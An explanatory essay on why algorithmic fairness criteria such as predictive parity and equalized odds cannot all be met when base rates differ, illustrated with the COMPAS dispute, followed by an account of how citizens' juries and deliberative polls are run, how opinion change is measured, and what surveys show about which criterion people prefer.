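# Citizens' juries and deliberative polls for choosing among incompatible AI fairness criteria: does discussion change people's views?

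## Fairness criteria that cannot all be met at once

Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether systems that make predictions about people treat groups and individuals fairly. Courts use such systems to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime, and lenders use them to estimate how likely an applicant is to repay. Researchers have defined many fairness criteria (also called fairness metrics), which are measurable conditions a system's decisions must meet to count as fair between groups or individuals. Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2025) count more than 20 popular ones in *EARN Fairness*.

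Some of the most reasonable fairness criteria conflict in almost any realistic setting, so somebody has to choose among them, and often engineers have done so. One proposal is to give the choice to citizens who have had time to study and discuss it. They could serve on a citizens' jury, a small, demographically mixed panel that hears witnesses over several days and gives a reasoned verdict. They could also take part in a deliberative poll, in which researchers survey a random sample of people before and after briefing, small-group discussion and questions to experts. In either form, the proposal depends on discussion affecting people's views, preferably for good reasons. To judge the evidence for that, readers first need to know what the criteria are and why they cannot all be met.

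### Four kinds of prediction

A predictive system takes in facts about a person and returns either a yes-or-no prediction or a score, which somebody turns into yes or no by picking a cut-off. Suppose the system predicts whether defendants will reoffend, and a positive prediction means "high risk". Once the outcomes are known, every defendant falls into one of four classes. True positives are defendants the system rated high risk who reoffended, and false positives are those it rated high risk who did not. False negatives are defendants it rated low risk who reoffended, and true negatives are those it rated low risk who did not.

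A "positive" prediction can be good or bad for the person it describes. At a bail hearing it can send a person to jail, so false positives harm defendants. At a bank it may mean "will probably repay", and the applicants harmed are then the false negatives.

Four shares summarise how a system does in a given group:

- The base rate, p, is the share of the group that truly has the outcome.
- The false positive rate, FPR, is the share flagged among people who do not have the outcome.
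- The false negative rate, FNR, is the share missed among people who do have it. The rest, 1 − FNR, is the true positive rate, TPR.
- The positive predictive value, PPV, is the share of flags that are right.

Much of the dispute arises because FPR and PPV both concern false alarms but have different denominators. FPR is the proportion flagged among people who would not reoffend, while PPV is the proportion who would reoffend among people flagged.

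### The criteria in words and symbols

Y = 1 means that a person actually has the outcome, Ŷ = 1 means that the system predicts it, and G is the person's group, a or b. The bar in P(… | …) means "among people who fit the description after the bar".

- Demographic parity, or statistical parity: each group receives positive predictions at the same rate. P(Ŷ = 1 | G = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = b).
- Predictive parity: a positive prediction is right equally often in each group. P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = a) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = b).
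- Equal opportunity: people who have the outcome receive a positive prediction at the same rate in each group. P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = b).
- Predictive equality: people who do not have the outcome receive a (wrong) positive prediction at the same rate in each group. P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = b).
- Equalized odds: equal opportunity and predictive equality together, so that false positive rates and false negative rates are both the same in each group.

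Three more criteria come up in the studies of public opinion. Conditional statistical parity requires equal rates of positive predictions among people who match on factors considered legitimate, such as the number of prior convictions. Consistency requires that similar individuals receive similar treatment. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) proposed the criterion of the same name, which requires that the decision about a person would have been the same if that person had belonged to a different demographic group.

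Each of the main criteria has a good argument behind it. Predictive parity ensures that a flag means the same thing in every group. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) point out in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that if the same score stands for different risks in two groups, anyone using it has an incentive to treat people with that score differently depending on their group. Equalized odds protects people who behave alike from being flagged at different rates, since harmless people in one group have done nothing to deserve being flagged more often than harmless people in another.

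Demographic parity can be checked without knowing anybody's true outcome. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) gives this as the reason the criterion appears in many legal and professional frameworks. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016), which introduced equalized odds and equal opportunity, raises two objections to demographic parity. A lender could satisfy it by accepting qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from the other, as long as it accepts the same percentage of each group. Demographic parity also rules out even a perfect predictor when base rates differ between groups.

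### Two groups of 100 people

A hypothetical system flags people as being at high risk of reoffending. Groups A and B have 100 people each, of whom 50 in A and 20 in B will reoffend. The system flags 60% of the future reoffenders in each group, 30 people in A and 12 in B, so it satisfies equal opportunity. Equal opportunity does not determine how many false alarms each group gets. The table compares two ways of tuning the system.

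| | Predictive parity: A | Predictive parity: B | Equalized odds: A | Equalized odds: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | 30 | 12 | 30 | 12 |
| False negatives | 20 | 8 | 20 | 8 |
| False positives | 20 | 8 | 10 | 16 |
| True negatives | 30 | 72 | 40 | 64 |
| Flags that are right (PPV) | 60% | 60% | 75% | 43% |
| False positive rate | 40% | 10% | 20% | 20% |
| Share of group flagged | 50% | 20% | 40% | 28% |

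With 20 false alarms in A and 8 in B, flags are correct 60% of the time in both groups, but people who would not reoffend have a 40% chance of being flagged in A and a 10% chance in B. With 10 false alarms in A and 16 in B, that chance is 20% in both groups, but flags are correct 75% of the time in A and only 43% of the time in B. Both settings fail demographic parity because they flag the two groups at different rates.

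These numbers are not a fluke. Consider any group of N people with base rate p. The number with the outcome is pN, and the system catches a share 1 − FNR of them, so the count of true positives is

TP = (1 − FNR) × p × N.

PPV is TP divided by all flags, TP + FP. Solving for the false positives gives

FP = TP × (1 − PPV) / PPV.

The false positive rate is FP divided by the (1 − p)N people who do not have the outcome. Put the pieces together and N drops out:

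FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR).

With predictive parity, this comes to 1 × (0.4/0.6) × 0.6 = 40% for group A and 0.25 × (0.4/0.6) × 0.6 = 10% for group B, as in the table.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used this identity to show that when base rates differ, a system with predictive parity cannot also have equal false positive and false negative rates. Designers must let false negative rates differ, let false positive rates differ, or abandon predictive parity, and the resulting disparity can be large. Suppose the designers of the made-up system keep flags correct 60% of the time and lower A's false positive rate to B's 10%. That allows 5 false alarms in A, and therefore only 7.5 correct flags. The system would then catch 15% of A's future reoffenders and 60% of B's.

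The conflict disappears in two cases. If base rates are equal, the first factor in the identity is the same for both groups. If the system raises no false alarms, PPV is 100% and the false positive rate is zero for both groups. Perfect prediction is the extreme form of the second case.

Kleinberg and colleagues proved a parallel result for scores. Their version of a reliable flag is calibration within groups, which means that 30% of the people who receive a score of 0.3 should turn out to have the outcome in each group. They also require the average score of people with the outcome to be the same in both groups, and likewise for people without it. The proof rests on the fact that calibration makes the total of all scores in a group equal to the number of people in it who have the outcome. Let p be a group's base rate, x the average score of people without the outcome, and y the average score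 of people with it. Then (1 − p)x + py = p must hold in each group. With the base rates of the example, that means 0.5x + 0.5y = 0.5 for A and 0.8x + 0.2y = 0.2 for B. The only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction. With equal base rates, the two equations are identical and have other solutions. The theorem holds however the scores are produced, so replacing the algorithm with a panel of judges would not remove the conflict.

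### Where demographic parity fits in

The share of a group that a system flags is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR, where p is the group's base rate, TPR is the true positive rate and FPR is the false positive rate. Under equalized odds, TPR and FPR are the same in both groups, so the gap between the two groups' shares is the difference in base rates multiplied by (TPR − FPR). Demographic parity requires this gap to be zero, which happens only if the base rates are equal or if TPR equals FPR, meaning the system does no better than chance at telling positives from negatives.

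Bargh and colleagues illustrate this conflict with a hypothetical bank that preselects mortgage applicants. Of 6,000 experienced workers, a third will repay on time, and of 2,000 young workers, a tenth will. If the bank selects 30% of all applicants regardless of merit, demographic parity and equalized odds both hold, but the selection is useless. If it selects 70% of those who would repay and 30% of those who would not, equalized odds holds, but demographic parity fails because 43% of experienced workers and 34% of young workers are selected. If it selects 30% of each group while still including 70% of those who would repay, demographic parity holds, but equalized odds fails because the false positive rate is 10% for experienced workers and 26% for young workers.

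Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, prove more generally that when base rates differ, no useful but imperfect score can meet any two of three conditions: demographic parity, equal error rates and having the same meaning in each group. The third condition is stricter than predictive parity because it covers people passed as low risk as well as people flagged. Predictive parity alone can be compatible with demographic parity. In the made-up example, the system could meet both by flagging 20 people in each group and being right about 12 of each 20, but it would then miss 76% of the reoffenders in A and 40% in B.

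Matsui Smola and Smola recount that researchers on educational and employment tests had already proposed rival definitions of fairness in the 1960s and 1970s and shown that these definitions could not all be met at the same time.

### How far "roughly fair" softens the conflict

A court or a bank rarely needs false positive rates to match exactly. But Kleinberg and colleagues proved that even approximate versions of their three conditions can all hold only when base rates are approximately equal or prediction is approximately perfect. "Approximately" is imprecise, and later work has tried to quantify it.

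Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, counted the combinations of false positive rate, false negative rate and positive predictive value that keep all three differences between two groups within a chosen margin. With no margin, such combinations existed only where the groups' base rates were equal. With a margin of five percentage points, many existed as long as the base rates differed by less than about 20 points. The researchers also tested 32 pairings of an outcome with an attribute such as sex or race, using five real datasets. In 29 of the 32, they found a selection of people that met all three conditions within a small margin.

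Whether the criteria can be met together depends on more than the size of the gap between groups' base rates. On a Ukrainian school exam in German, with base rates of 27% for rural and 9% for urban pupils, there was no solution. In American census data on commuting times, the gap between racial groups was larger, at 21 points rather than 18, but the base rates were closer to 50% and solutions were available over a wide range.

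This is encouraging, but Bell and colleagues made their selections already knowing the true outcomes, which is a large limitation. They show that a fair selection exists but leave open whether anyone can train a model to find it. Someone also has to decide how big a difference is tolerable, and people who disagree can bargain over that.

Matsui Smola and Smola give a lower bound on the combined violation of demographic parity and equalized odds for a yes-or-no decision. The gap between groups in the share flagged, plus the larger of the gaps in true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR), is always at least the base-rate gap multiplied by (TPR − FPR) in either group. In the worked example under equalized odds, the bound is 0.30 × 0.40, or 12 points, which is exactly the difference between 40% and 28% flagged. If the base rates were 15 points apart and TPR − FPR stayed the same,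 the bound would be half as large.

Another approach is to change the base rates. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) describes a modelled world without discrimination, in which the outcome no longer depends on group membership. The criteria stop conflicting there because the base rates are equal. But someone has to decide what the world would have looked like without discrimination, which is hardly easier than choosing among the criteria.

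### The COMPAS dispute

The conflict became public in 2016. COMPAS, a tool made by the company Northpointe, gives American defendants a risk score from 1 to 10. The news organisation ProPublica analysed scores from Broward County, Florida, and called the tool biased against black defendants. According to Chouldechova's summary of the findings, black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely to be rated high-risk as white defendants who did not reoffend, and black defendants who did reoffend were about half as likely to be rated low-risk as white defendants who did. Northpointe replied that COMPAS satisfied predictive parity, and other researchers found that it was also calibrated.

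Both sides had their facts right. In data on 6,150 defendants, Chouldechova found recidivism rates of 51% among black defendants and 39% among white defendants. Given those base rates and flags that were about equally reliable for both groups, at least one error rate had to differ between them. Equalizing false positive rates while keeping predictive parity would have meant missing around 70% of the black defendants who went on to reoffend. But letting positive predictive value differ by as little as five points allowed a fairly wide range of error rates, which fits what Bell and colleagues later found for base-rate gaps of this size.

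### What is left to judgment

Anyone who knows the base rates can calculate which criteria can be met together and what is lost by moving from one to another. A citizens' jury cannot change the mathematical identity through discussion, and an expert witness can explain it in an afternoon. Calculation cannot settle which error matters more, or to whom. In the worked example, it shows that moving from predictive parity to equalized odds flags 10 fewer harmless people in A and 8 more in B, but not whether that is an improvement.

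Which fairness criterion seems most important depends on what happens to the people who are flagged. Chouldechova considers a rule that gives flagged defendants the longest permitted sentence and everyone else the shortest. Among people who would not have reoffended, the gap in average sentence between the groups equals the gap in false positive rates times the difference between the two sentences. Under this rule, predictive equality looks urgent. If a flag brings extra tutoring or a place on a support programme, the people with a complaint are the ones the system missed, and equal opportunity looks more important. False negatives matter in sentencing too, because missed reoffenders have victims. Chouldechova cites estimates that a false negative is from 2.6 to more than 15 times as costly as a false positive, a range wide enough to support quite different policies.

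Fairness between groups also competes with other aims. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, show that the rule which best protects public safety, for a given cost of detention, applies one risk threshold to every defendant. Satisfying demographic parity or predictive equality with the least loss of safety generally requires a separate threshold for each group. A court might detain white defendants who score above 4 but black defendants only if they score above 6. People who take equality to mean one standard for all will find that intolerable, though others may well accept it if their concern is the harmless people counted in the false positive rate. Pierson (2017), in *Demographics and discussion influence views on algorithmic fairness*, treats the choice between criteria as a value judgment on which people may disagree.

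Even the base rates call for some judgment. Courts record who gets caught, which is not the same as who reoffends. According to FBI figures cited by Chouldechova, the police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If the police catch offenders from one group more often than offenders from another, part of the gap in recorded base rates comes from policing, and that error affects every rate computed from the records. A panel would have to decide how far to trust the records before it could weigh one criterion against another.

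## How citizens' juries and deliberative polls are run and how change is measured

Citizens' juries and deliberative polls differ in how many people take part, how organisers recruit them and what they must produce at the end. These differences affect what a researcher can learn about whether participants' views changed.

### Running a citizens' jury

Ned Crosby, an American political scientist, devised the citizens' jury in 1971 while writing a doctoral thesis on social ethics. He wanted a process that would strengthen reason and empathy among citizens discussing a public question, according to the Jefferson Center's *Our History*. He founded the Jefferson Center in 1974 to develop the idea and refined the basics there until 1983.

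The Center's juries usually have 12 to 24 members and meet for three to six consecutive days, but other organisers use different sizes and schedules. *Models of representative deliberative processes*, Česnulaitytė's chapter in a study for the OECD, puts the average at 34 jurors and 4.1 days of meetings. Canadian and Australian juries tend to have 36 to 45 members and to meet over several weekends, because their organisers think people need the time in between to learn. The EPA, the American environmental regulator, recommends only 8 to 12 people. DemocracyNext's *Assembling an Assembly Guide* notes that much the same process is called a "jury", "panel", "council" or "assembly", depending on its size and the country.

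The more careful way to recruit jurors is a lottery in two stages. Organisers post 10,000 to 20,000 invitations to randomly chosen households, then draw the jury at random from those who accept, in proportions that match the population on characteristics such as age and gender. The Australian foundation newDemocracy sends its invitations to physical addresses so that they reach tenants and people missing from the electoral roll (*What is a Citizens' Jury?*). A cheaper way is to advertise. The organisers of two British juries on AI in 2019 advertised mainly on a job website and picked 36 of 451 applicants to match the census (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021, *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*). They also matched the jurors' prior comfort with automated decisions to a national survey, and telephoned applicants to screen out experts and people with a special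 interest in the result. Each juror received £500 for five days, plus £25 for expenses. Jurors are paid because fewer kinds of people could afford to come without a stipend, according to the Jefferson Center's *Citizens Juries in Our Government*.

Before the jury meets, the organisers decide on the question, write the briefs for witnesses and plan each day. In the British juries, an oversight panel of three people who knew the topic and had no stake in the verdict checked all this material for bias. Some witnesses argued for a position and others gave a neutral account, and jurors could question all of them. Between these sessions, the jurors worked in groups of three or six, listing advantages and disadvantages on flip charts and reporting back to the full jury. Two facilitators ran the meetings. In newDemocracy's podcast interview *Episode 1* (2020), Crosby and Pat Benn, who worked with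 him on juries, advise facilitators to keep their own bias out and to lead the process without dominating the people.

On the last day, the jurors agree on recommendations or vote on them. Under the EPA guidance, whoever commissioned the jury must then follow the recommendations or explain why not.

### Running a deliberative poll

James Fishkin, a political scientist now at Stanford University, devised the deliberative poll in 1988 and held the first one in Manchester in 1994. *What is Deliberative Polling®?*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, reports more than 150 of them in over 50 countries and jurisdictions. Fishkin holds the trademark and has directed or advised every event, so much of the published evidence comes from people who helped run the events they evaluated.

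A deliberative poll starts as an ordinary survey. For the Manchester event, which was about crime, interviewers questioned 869 randomly selected British voters, then invited them to spend a weekend discussing the same issues. They offered £50, a good hotel and the chance to appear on television, and 301 people came. In *Considered Opinions*, Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell compared participants with the people who stayed at home and found significant differences on 14 of 102 items. The main one was that participants knew somewhat more about law and politics. The researchers could make this comparison only because they had interviewed everyone before inviting them.

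Participants receive a briefing document that sets out the main proposals and the arguments for and against each. *Experimenting with a Democratic Ideal* (Fishkin and Luskin, 2005) reports that an advisory board of people with competing interests typically checks the document for balance and accuracy, and often supervises the choice of experts too. The organisers randomly assign participants to small groups. Trained moderators encourage quiet members to speak, restrain talkative ones and make sure the group discusses every major argument in the briefing. Each group also prepares questions for panels of experts and politicians. In Manchester, participants spent five and a half hours in small groups and five with the panels. They then confidentially completed the same questionnaire they had answered in their first interview.

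The format has changed little since then. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) describes America in One Room, a 2019 event in Dallas. There, 523 registered voters met in groups of about 13 for 90-minute sessions and rated 47 proposals from 0 to 10 before and after the event. Deliberative polls average 226 people and 1.6 days, according to Česnulaitytė.

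A poll therefore has several times as many people as a jury and less than half the time. Fishkin (2006), in *Strategies of Public Consultation*, objects that juries often begin with volunteers and are too small to credibly represent the public. The point about size is sound, since on an evenly split question even a perfectly random sample of 18 people has a margin of error of about 23 percentage points, compared with 6 or 7 for 226 people. But a fairness criterion takes time to understand, and four days of hearing witnesses may give jurors a firmer grasp of false positive rates than a weekend would.

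Polls can also meet online. In the early 2000s, organisers lent computers to people who had none, gave everyone a microphone and held weekly discussions of an hour or so. The Stanford Online Deliberation Platform now runs discussions without human moderators. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) describes how the software places participants in rooms of typically 5 to 12 people, shows a queue of those waiting to speak and gives each speaker up to 45 seconds. The group can vote to move to the next item, and at the end its members draft, edit and rank questions for an expert panel. A 2022 event on rules for virtual worlds used the platform for 2,069 small groups in 19 languages, which would otherwise have needed a large staff of moderators. A speaker can give a reason in 45 seconds but can hardly explain why predictive parity and equalized odds conflict, so participants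 have to learn most of the technical background from the briefing.

### A joint verdict or a private answer

Members of a citizens' jury have to produce a joint result, while participants in a deliberative poll only have to agree on which questions to put to the experts. Fishkin and Luskin compare the poll's final questionnaire to a secret ballot and suggest that it may reduce pressure to conform to the group.

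Social psychologists distinguish informational influence, where people treat what others say as evidence, from normative influence, where they go along with others to be accepted or to avoid a quarrel. A joint verdict should increase normative influence, since a juror who holds out does so in front of colleagues who want to finish. A poll participant can appear to agree throughout the discussion and still answer the final questionnaire as they see fit. If that reasoning holds, a change of view in a poll is better evidence of persuasion than the same change in a jury.

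In practice the contrast is less sharp. The British jurors chose their preferred AI systems by anonymous electronic vote, and poll participants still spend a weekend among people whose approval they may want. *Citizen Deliberation on Nuclear Power* (2010) reports an experiment in which 135 Finns discussed whether their country should build a sixth nuclear power plant. They were randomly assigned to small groups that either decided by secret ballot or had to write a common statement. The two kinds of group did not differ systematically in opinion change or signs of social pressure, but people in the common-statement groups learned more.

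This makes it harder to assume that reaching a verdict makes people conform, and it suggests a benefit, perhaps because people who must agree on wording have to address each other's objections. But the 135 participants formed only a modest number of small groups, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. The groups that voted by ballot also had to reach a decision, unlike participants in a deliberative poll.

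### What it can mean for views to move

The simplest measure is net change, the difference between a group's average answer before and after. Policymakers can use it to see whether the public's position would shift. Net change is rarely very large, and Luskin and colleagues regard one point on a five-point scale as close to the most anyone could hope for, because many people start near the position they end up with and movements in opposite directions cancel.

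Individual change measures how far each participant moved, which a group average can hide. When the Manchester participants were asked again whether the death penalty was right for some crimes, 42% gave a different answer and 21% changed sides (counting moves into or out of the neutral position), but the average only went from 3.80 to 3.79.

Some of the change in answers between surveys is noise. People dislike admitting that they have no view, and Fishkin recounts that large percentages of Americans gave pollsters an opinion on the "Public Affairs Act of 1975", which never existed. Someone who makes up an answer in one survey may well make up a different one in the next. Few people have ever thought about predictive parity, so many first answers about fairness criteria are likely to be made up too.

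Researchers also measure how spread out a group's answers are, usually with the variance, which is roughly the average squared distance between each person's answer and the group's average. If the variance falls, members' answers have become more alike, which is called homogenization. In group polarization, the group's average moves further towards the extreme it already leaned to. Both can happen at once, as when a mildly favourable group ends up united and strongly favourable.

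People who start with no opinion need to be analyzed separately. In the 2022 online event, the share of "no opinion" answers fell from 7.3% to 3.3% among participants, and from 9.4% to 7.6% among people who only filled in the surveys. Every before-and-after comparison, including those of Goyal and colleagues, leaves out people who gave no first answer. On a subject as unfamiliar as fairness criteria, the main effect of discussion could be to help people form a first opinion, which net change would not measure.

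A jury's verdict is a poor guide to how many jurors changed their minds. If 18 jurors start out split nine to nine, one juror changing sides produces a majority, but if they start at fifteen to three, five can change sides without altering the result.

### The same average with opposite stories

Suppose five people rate, from 0 to 10, the proposal that a court's risk tool should satisfy predictive parity. The table shows two ways their discussion could turn out.

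| | Before | After, version 1 | After, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Ben | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Carla | 5 | 6 | 10 |
| Dev | 7 | 8 | 4 |
| Eva | 9 | 10 | 8 |
| Average | 5 | 6 | 6 |

In both versions the average rises by one point and the final answers are 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, so the spread is also the same. In version 1 everyone moves up by one point, and Ana is still the firmest opponent and Eva the firmest supporter. In version 2 Ana switches from opposing the proposal to supporting it, and Dev switches from supporting it to opposing it.

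Opinion reordering captures the difference. Goyal and colleagues measure it with Kendall's rank correlation, written τ (tau). Take every possible pair of people and ask who was more favourable before and who was more favourable after. If C pairs keep their order, D pairs reverse it and there are n people, then

τ = (C − D) / [n(n − 1)/2].

The denominator is the number of pairs, which is 10 for five people. In version 1 all ten pairs keep their order, so τ = 1. In version 2 four pairs reverse (Ana and Ben, Ana and Dev, Carla and Dev, Carla and Eva) and six do not, so τ = (6 − 4)/10 = 0.2. Reversing every pair would give −1. Moving everyone by the same amount, or pulling everyone proportionally closer to the average, leaves τ at 1. Real surveys contain many ties, which Goyal and colleagues break by adding the same tiny random number to both of a person's answers. Two people who tie both times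 then do not count as having swapped places.

Goyal and colleagues suggest that movement in parallel is consistent with conformity, while reshuffling may mean that people engaged with the arguments. This is plausible, but τ alone cannot establish it. τ stays at 1 if one good argument persuades everyone a little, and it would be about zero on average if five people answered at random, without thinking.

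### Why a control group is needed

People who answer the same questions twice give different answers even if nobody has briefed them or talked to them. News events may have changed their views, they may have kept thinking after the first survey, or they may have guessed both times. People with extreme first answers are especially likely to look more moderate the second time, since someone who answered 10 on a scale from 0 to 10 can only move down. Goyal and colleagues calculate that if both answers were random numbers on that scale, the correlation between a person's first answer and later change would still be about −0.71, which researchers could easily mistake for evidence that discussion moderates extreme views.

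A control group of comparable people who answer both surveys without taking part shows how much views change without deliberation. In the 2022 online event, the median τ across 71 questions was 0.248 among participants and 0.296 among controls, which means that about 38 in every 100 pairs swapped order among participants and about 35 among controls. Participants reordered more on 69 of the 71 questions, so the extra movement is probably real, but without the controls a reader would have attributed all the reordering to deliberation. Controls also grew more alike on all but two questions, so without a control group researchers could mistake that convergence for an effect of discussion.

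Control groups vary in quality. In the 2022 event, people were randomly assigned either to deliberate or only to answer surveys. Other polls use a separate random sample as the control group, which works nearly as well if the people who turn up resemble those who were invited. Some organisers survey the controls only once, around the time participants finish. The Manchester poll had no control group, so its figures show that answers changed over those weeks but not how much of the change the event caused.

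Even a good control group shows only the combined effect of everything from the invitation to the last session. Participants start reading and talking about the subject at home as soon as they know they are going. Before a Danish referendum on the euro, organisers surveyed participants an extra time, on arrival. Fishkin and Luskin report that supporters and opponents had each mostly learned facts that suited their own side in the preceding weeks, then learned facts that suited the other side over the weekend. Without such extra surveys, or groups that receive only the briefing, researchers cannot separate the effect of discussion from that of reading.

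Juries usually have no control group. If jurors fill in a questionnaire on the first and last days, any difference combines the effect of the jury with changes that would have happened anyway. If they vote only at the end, there is no way to measure change. Running two juries on the same plan, as the British organisers did, gives some idea of how much a result depends on who the jurors are, but it cannot show what the same people would have thought without taking part. Juries do provide a close record of the considerations people raised and the compromises they would accept, which a questionnaire captures poorly.

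### Where organisers can steer the result

A control group does not correct for a slanted event. A one-sided briefing will change participants' views but not those of the controls, and the difference between the two groups will still be statistically sound.

The same conflict between criteria can be put to jurors as different questions, and the wording can favor one criterion from the start. Asking how a court can avoid flagging harmless people in one group more often than in another steers jurors toward equalized odds, while asking how a "high risk" label can mean the same for everyone steers them toward predictive parity.

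The shortlist of options matters as much, because no panel can study every fairness criterion. If it left out tolerating a small gap on several criteria at once, the choice would be starker than it needs to be. The British organisers gave jurors three AI systems, each more accurate and less explainable than the last, and set the accuracy levels to make the choice clear rather than to match real systems. This is a fair way to find out what people value, but jurors who doubted that accuracy and explainability had to conflict could not vote for a system that offered both.

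Witnesses supply most of the arguments that jurors later repeat to one another. A balanced witness list for a jury on the COMPAS dispute would need people to defend ProPublica's emphasis on error rates and Northpointe's emphasis on the reliability of the scores, with equal skill and equal time. It is harder to ensure that the order of discussion doesn't favour one criterion. Every room in a Stanford online session follows the same agenda, so if a criterion benefits from being discussed first, it benefits in every room, and comparing rooms will not reveal the effect. Organisers could test for it by randomising the order.

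The usual safeguard is to share control with people who disagree. According to Fishkin, advisory groups of all the relevant stakeholders supervised the briefing, questionnaire, agenda and expert panels for eight deliberative polls on energy in Texas, which were sponsored by regulated electric utilities. Van der Veer and colleagues also separated the researchers who designed and ran the British juries from those who analysed what jurors said. Such precautions can fail to convince people. *Risks and lessons from the deliberative wave* describes a South Australian jury on a nuclear waste facility whose process people perceived as biased, and the state has not convened another citizens' jury since.

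## Surveys of which criterion people prefer before any discussion

Since the late 2010s, researchers have asked members of the public about fairness criteria, usually one person at a time. None of the studies in this section included group discussion. Most participants had firm ideas about what counts as unfair treatment but much less settled preferences among the criteria.

### A different favourite in each survey

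Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019), in *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, inferred which fairness criterion online workers followed from their judgments of algorithms. Each worker saw ten imaginary people, marked with their race, sex and true outcome, alongside the predictions of two equally accurate algorithms, and said which algorithm was more discriminatory and why. Software then chose the next pair of algorithms to identify, within 20 rounds, which of four criteria the worker was following, if any: demographic parity, equal accuracy, equal false negative rates or equal false discovery rates (the same as predictive parity).

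One hundred workers judged predictions of reoffending, and another hundred judged predictions of skin cancer. Demographic parity matched the judgments of 80% of workers in the crime scenario and 73% in the cancer scenario, and no other criterion matched those of more than 4%. The researchers had expected equal error rates to match the most workers' judgments for crime and equal accuracy to do so for cancer.

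Demographic parity is also the only one of the four criteria that a worker can check without looking at the true outcomes, so some may have judged the part of the display that was easier to read. Srivastava and colleagues tried to rule this out by showing 20 people per scenario the calculated disparities for every criterion. Demographic parity still fitted the responses of 17 of 20 people in the crime scenario, but only 9 of 20 in the cancer scenario. They call the finding robust, which is fair for the crime scenario but too strong for the cancer one. Without having discussed the question, one worker wrote afterwards, "is it discriminatory to predict correctly?" This is close to Hardt and colleagues' objection that demographic parity can rule out a perfect predictor.

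*Utility on the brain* (Kandul, Hertweck and Leicht-Deobald, 2026) summarizes two later surveys that had different results. In a 2020 survey about bail by Harrison and colleagues, a slim majority preferred equal false positive rates to equal accuracy and demographic parity, though a substantial minority disagreed. In a survey about screening job applicants by Sengewald and colleagues, people thought systems built for equal opportunity or equalized odds were fairer than systems built for demographic parity. The subject alone probably doesn't explain the different bail result, because bail is close to Srivastava's crime scenario. Kandul and colleagues point to differences in method, since some researchers show people the trade-off between criteria and others infer a preference from reactions to a system's output.

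Cheng, Bullock and colleagues (2021), in *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems*, interviewed eight social work students and four parents about software that helps staff decide which reports of child abuse to investigate. They asked whether each of three criteria should hold for each of five characteristics, such as the child's age and the family's race. The interviewees supported equalized odds in 67% of their answers, demographic parity in 43%, and leaving the characteristic out of the model in 42%. But the interviewers described equalized odds as equal accuracy for each group, which is hard to reject, and many interviewees would have accepted unequal accuracy to avoid lowering overall accuracy. Among interviewees worried about racism, some wanted to hide race from the system to keep racism out, while others wanted the system to use race to correct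 for past racism.

Srivastava and colleagues found that preferences did not vary significantly by sex, race, age, education or politics, although Pierson found differences between women and men. Srivastava and colleagues argue that the right criterion for a system is the one that matches people's idea of fairness in that setting. *Where Is the Normative Proof?* (2020) objects that this assumes people are good judges of what is actually fair. The objection is stronger when the criterion people prefer depends on how researchers ask. It is one reason to prefer the judgment of people who have studied the question to a quick poll.

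### One criterion for age, another for nationality

Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026), in *I think this is fair*, gave people without AI training much more time and choice. Thirty participants each spent nearly two hours with a researcher, examining a model that rated loan applicants' credit as good or bad from 20 facts about them. Participants first chose and ranked the personal features on which the system should not discriminate. For each feature, they then picked one of eight criteria or devised their own, and set the largest departure from perfect fairness they would accept, from 0% to 100%. Finally, they could revise their ranking. The software explained each criterion and its strengths and limitations in plain language, with charts and a worked calculation.

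The analysis covers 26 of the 30 participants. The researchers excluded the other four, who thought fairness meant basing the decision on whether a person could afford the loan, because the study was about how outcomes differ between people. A citizens' jury could not exclude such members and would have to decide whether to include their view among the options.

Participants chose about six features each. Gender and being a foreign worker were the most common, chosen by 21 people each, followed by age with 20, but 15 people also chose whether the applicant had given a telephone number. Participants made 128 pairings of a feature with a criterion. Counterfactual fairness accounted for 31, participants' own criteria for 28, equal opportunity for 20, conditional statistical parity and consistency for 18 each, and equalized odds for 10. Nobody chose demographic parity, which was by far the most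 popular criterion in 2019. Predictive equality and predictive parity shared the remaining three pairings, so predictive parity, the criterion Northpointe used to defend COMPAS, had at most three.

Twenty of the 26 people used different criteria for different features. Eight used two criteria, ten used three and two used four. The table shows some common pairings.

| Feature | A leading choice of criterion | Reason participants gave | Average departure accepted |
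|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Counterfactual fairness | Age is irrelevant, so changing it should change nothing | 6% |
| Telephone number | Counterfactual fairness | The same | 4.75% |
| Foreign worker | Equalized odds | Both groups should have equal chances, whether or not their credit is really good | 3.2% |
| Number of dependents | Conditional statistical parity | Dependents affect other circumstances, so the comparison should take those into account | 3.5% |

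For gender, participants most often proposed their own criterion, usually a combination of two existing ones. Two people wanted both counterfactual fairness, so that gender would have no influence, and equal opportunity, so that people who could actually repay would get what they deserved.

People seem to have reasons for switching between criteria. Those who think age has nothing to do with repaying a loan want it to have no effect, while those who think dependents do matter want similar applicants compared with each other. Cheng and colleagues' interviewees mostly gave consistent answers across characteristics, but they had only three criteria to consider and could support or reject each one separately. If most people's preference depends on the feature, a jury that votes once between predictive parity and equalized odds may be averaging several different views from each member. Its members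 could also appear to change their minds because the conversation had moved from age to nationality.

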